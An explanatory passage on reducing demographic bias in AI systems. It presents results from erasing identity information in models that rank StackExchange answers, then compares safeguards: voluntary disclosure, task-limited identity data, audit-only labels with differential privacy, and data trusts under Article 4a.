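| | Gap, StackOverflow | Accuracy, StackOverflow | Gap, Mathematics | Accuracy, Mathematics | Gap, English | Accuracy, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 11.5 | 67.4% | 9.7 | 61.0% | 10.1 | 59.3% |
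| Erasure with country labels | 3.4 | 66.8% | 7.1 | 60.9% | 9.8 | 59.5% |
| Erasure with profile text | 2.0 | 65.1% | 4.2 | 57.1% | 9.4 | 57.8% |

On StackOverflow, a site for programmers, erasure based on profile text reduced the gap more than erasure based on the labels. Removing 50 random directions left the gap at 10.8, so the method was not simply destroying information at random. Neither kind of erasure helped much on the site about the English language.

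The loss of accuracy is larger than it looks, because half of the answers in each test were helpful and guessing would be right 50% of the time. On the mathematics site, the edit reduced the models' advantage over guessing from 11 points to about 7, a loss of roughly a third.

One likely reason is that profiles contain more than identity. In one of the paper's examples, a contributor to the English site mentions a degree in linguistics. If linguists write better answers about English, erasing whatever correlates with such profiles will also remove signs of a good answer. Erasure with labels has the same weakness, but here the developer doesn't choose which attribute to remove.

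Shao and colleagues still needed labels to check whether the method worked, and they had to guess some of them, such as gender, from display names. The method reduced the gap between men and women on three of the sites but widened it from 0.3 to 1.5 on StackOverflow, and a developer without labels wouldn't have known. The method also protects privacy only partly, because a profile may reveal more about a person than a single label would. The researchers warn that others could misuse such methods to infer private attributes.

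### Comparing the safeguards

Voluntary disclosure works best for information that only the user can decide, such as which pronouns to use. It gives people control over what information the system has, and the system doesn't have to guess gender from a voice. It works less well for audits because the people who decline may differ from those who answer. The choice is also less free than it looks if a woman who doesn't state her gender gets masculine translations. Andrus and Villeneuve argue that a banner with an "accept all" button isn't meaningful consent. They suggest that companies tell people how their data has been used and ask whether they still agree.

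Limiting identity information to one task reduces the harm it can do elsewhere. A translation app, for example, can pass a user's gender only to the component that chooses word endings. This is harder with chatbots, since many remember facts about a user and bring them into later conversations. Haq and Saldías warn that someone who once mentioned being Black could keep getting worse answers without knowing why. A developer can test for this by changing only the remembered identity and checking whether answers to unrelated questions change, though deciding which questions are unrelated takes judgement.

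Keeping labels only for audits gives stronger protection against stereotyping, because the system that answers users never receives them. The labels can still leak until the company deletes them. Andrus and Villeneuve describe several technical protections, including differential privacy and calculations on encrypted data. Differential privacy hides each person's contribution to a result, usually by adding random noise. The noise distorts results most for small groups. An error of 10 posts changes a rate by 0.2 percentage points in a group of 5,000 posts, but by 20 points in a group of 50.

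Another proposal is to leave the data with an independent trust or a cooperative run by the people the data describe. Members could choose the categories and help decide what counts as unfair treatment. In Europe, a company that relied on Article 4a might find this difficult, because the article forbids giving other parties access to special-category data. A trust that collected the data itself, with its members' consent, might avoid the problem. Article 4a also requires a company to delete its labels after correcting a bias, so the company has to collect new ones to find out whether the next update brings the bias back.
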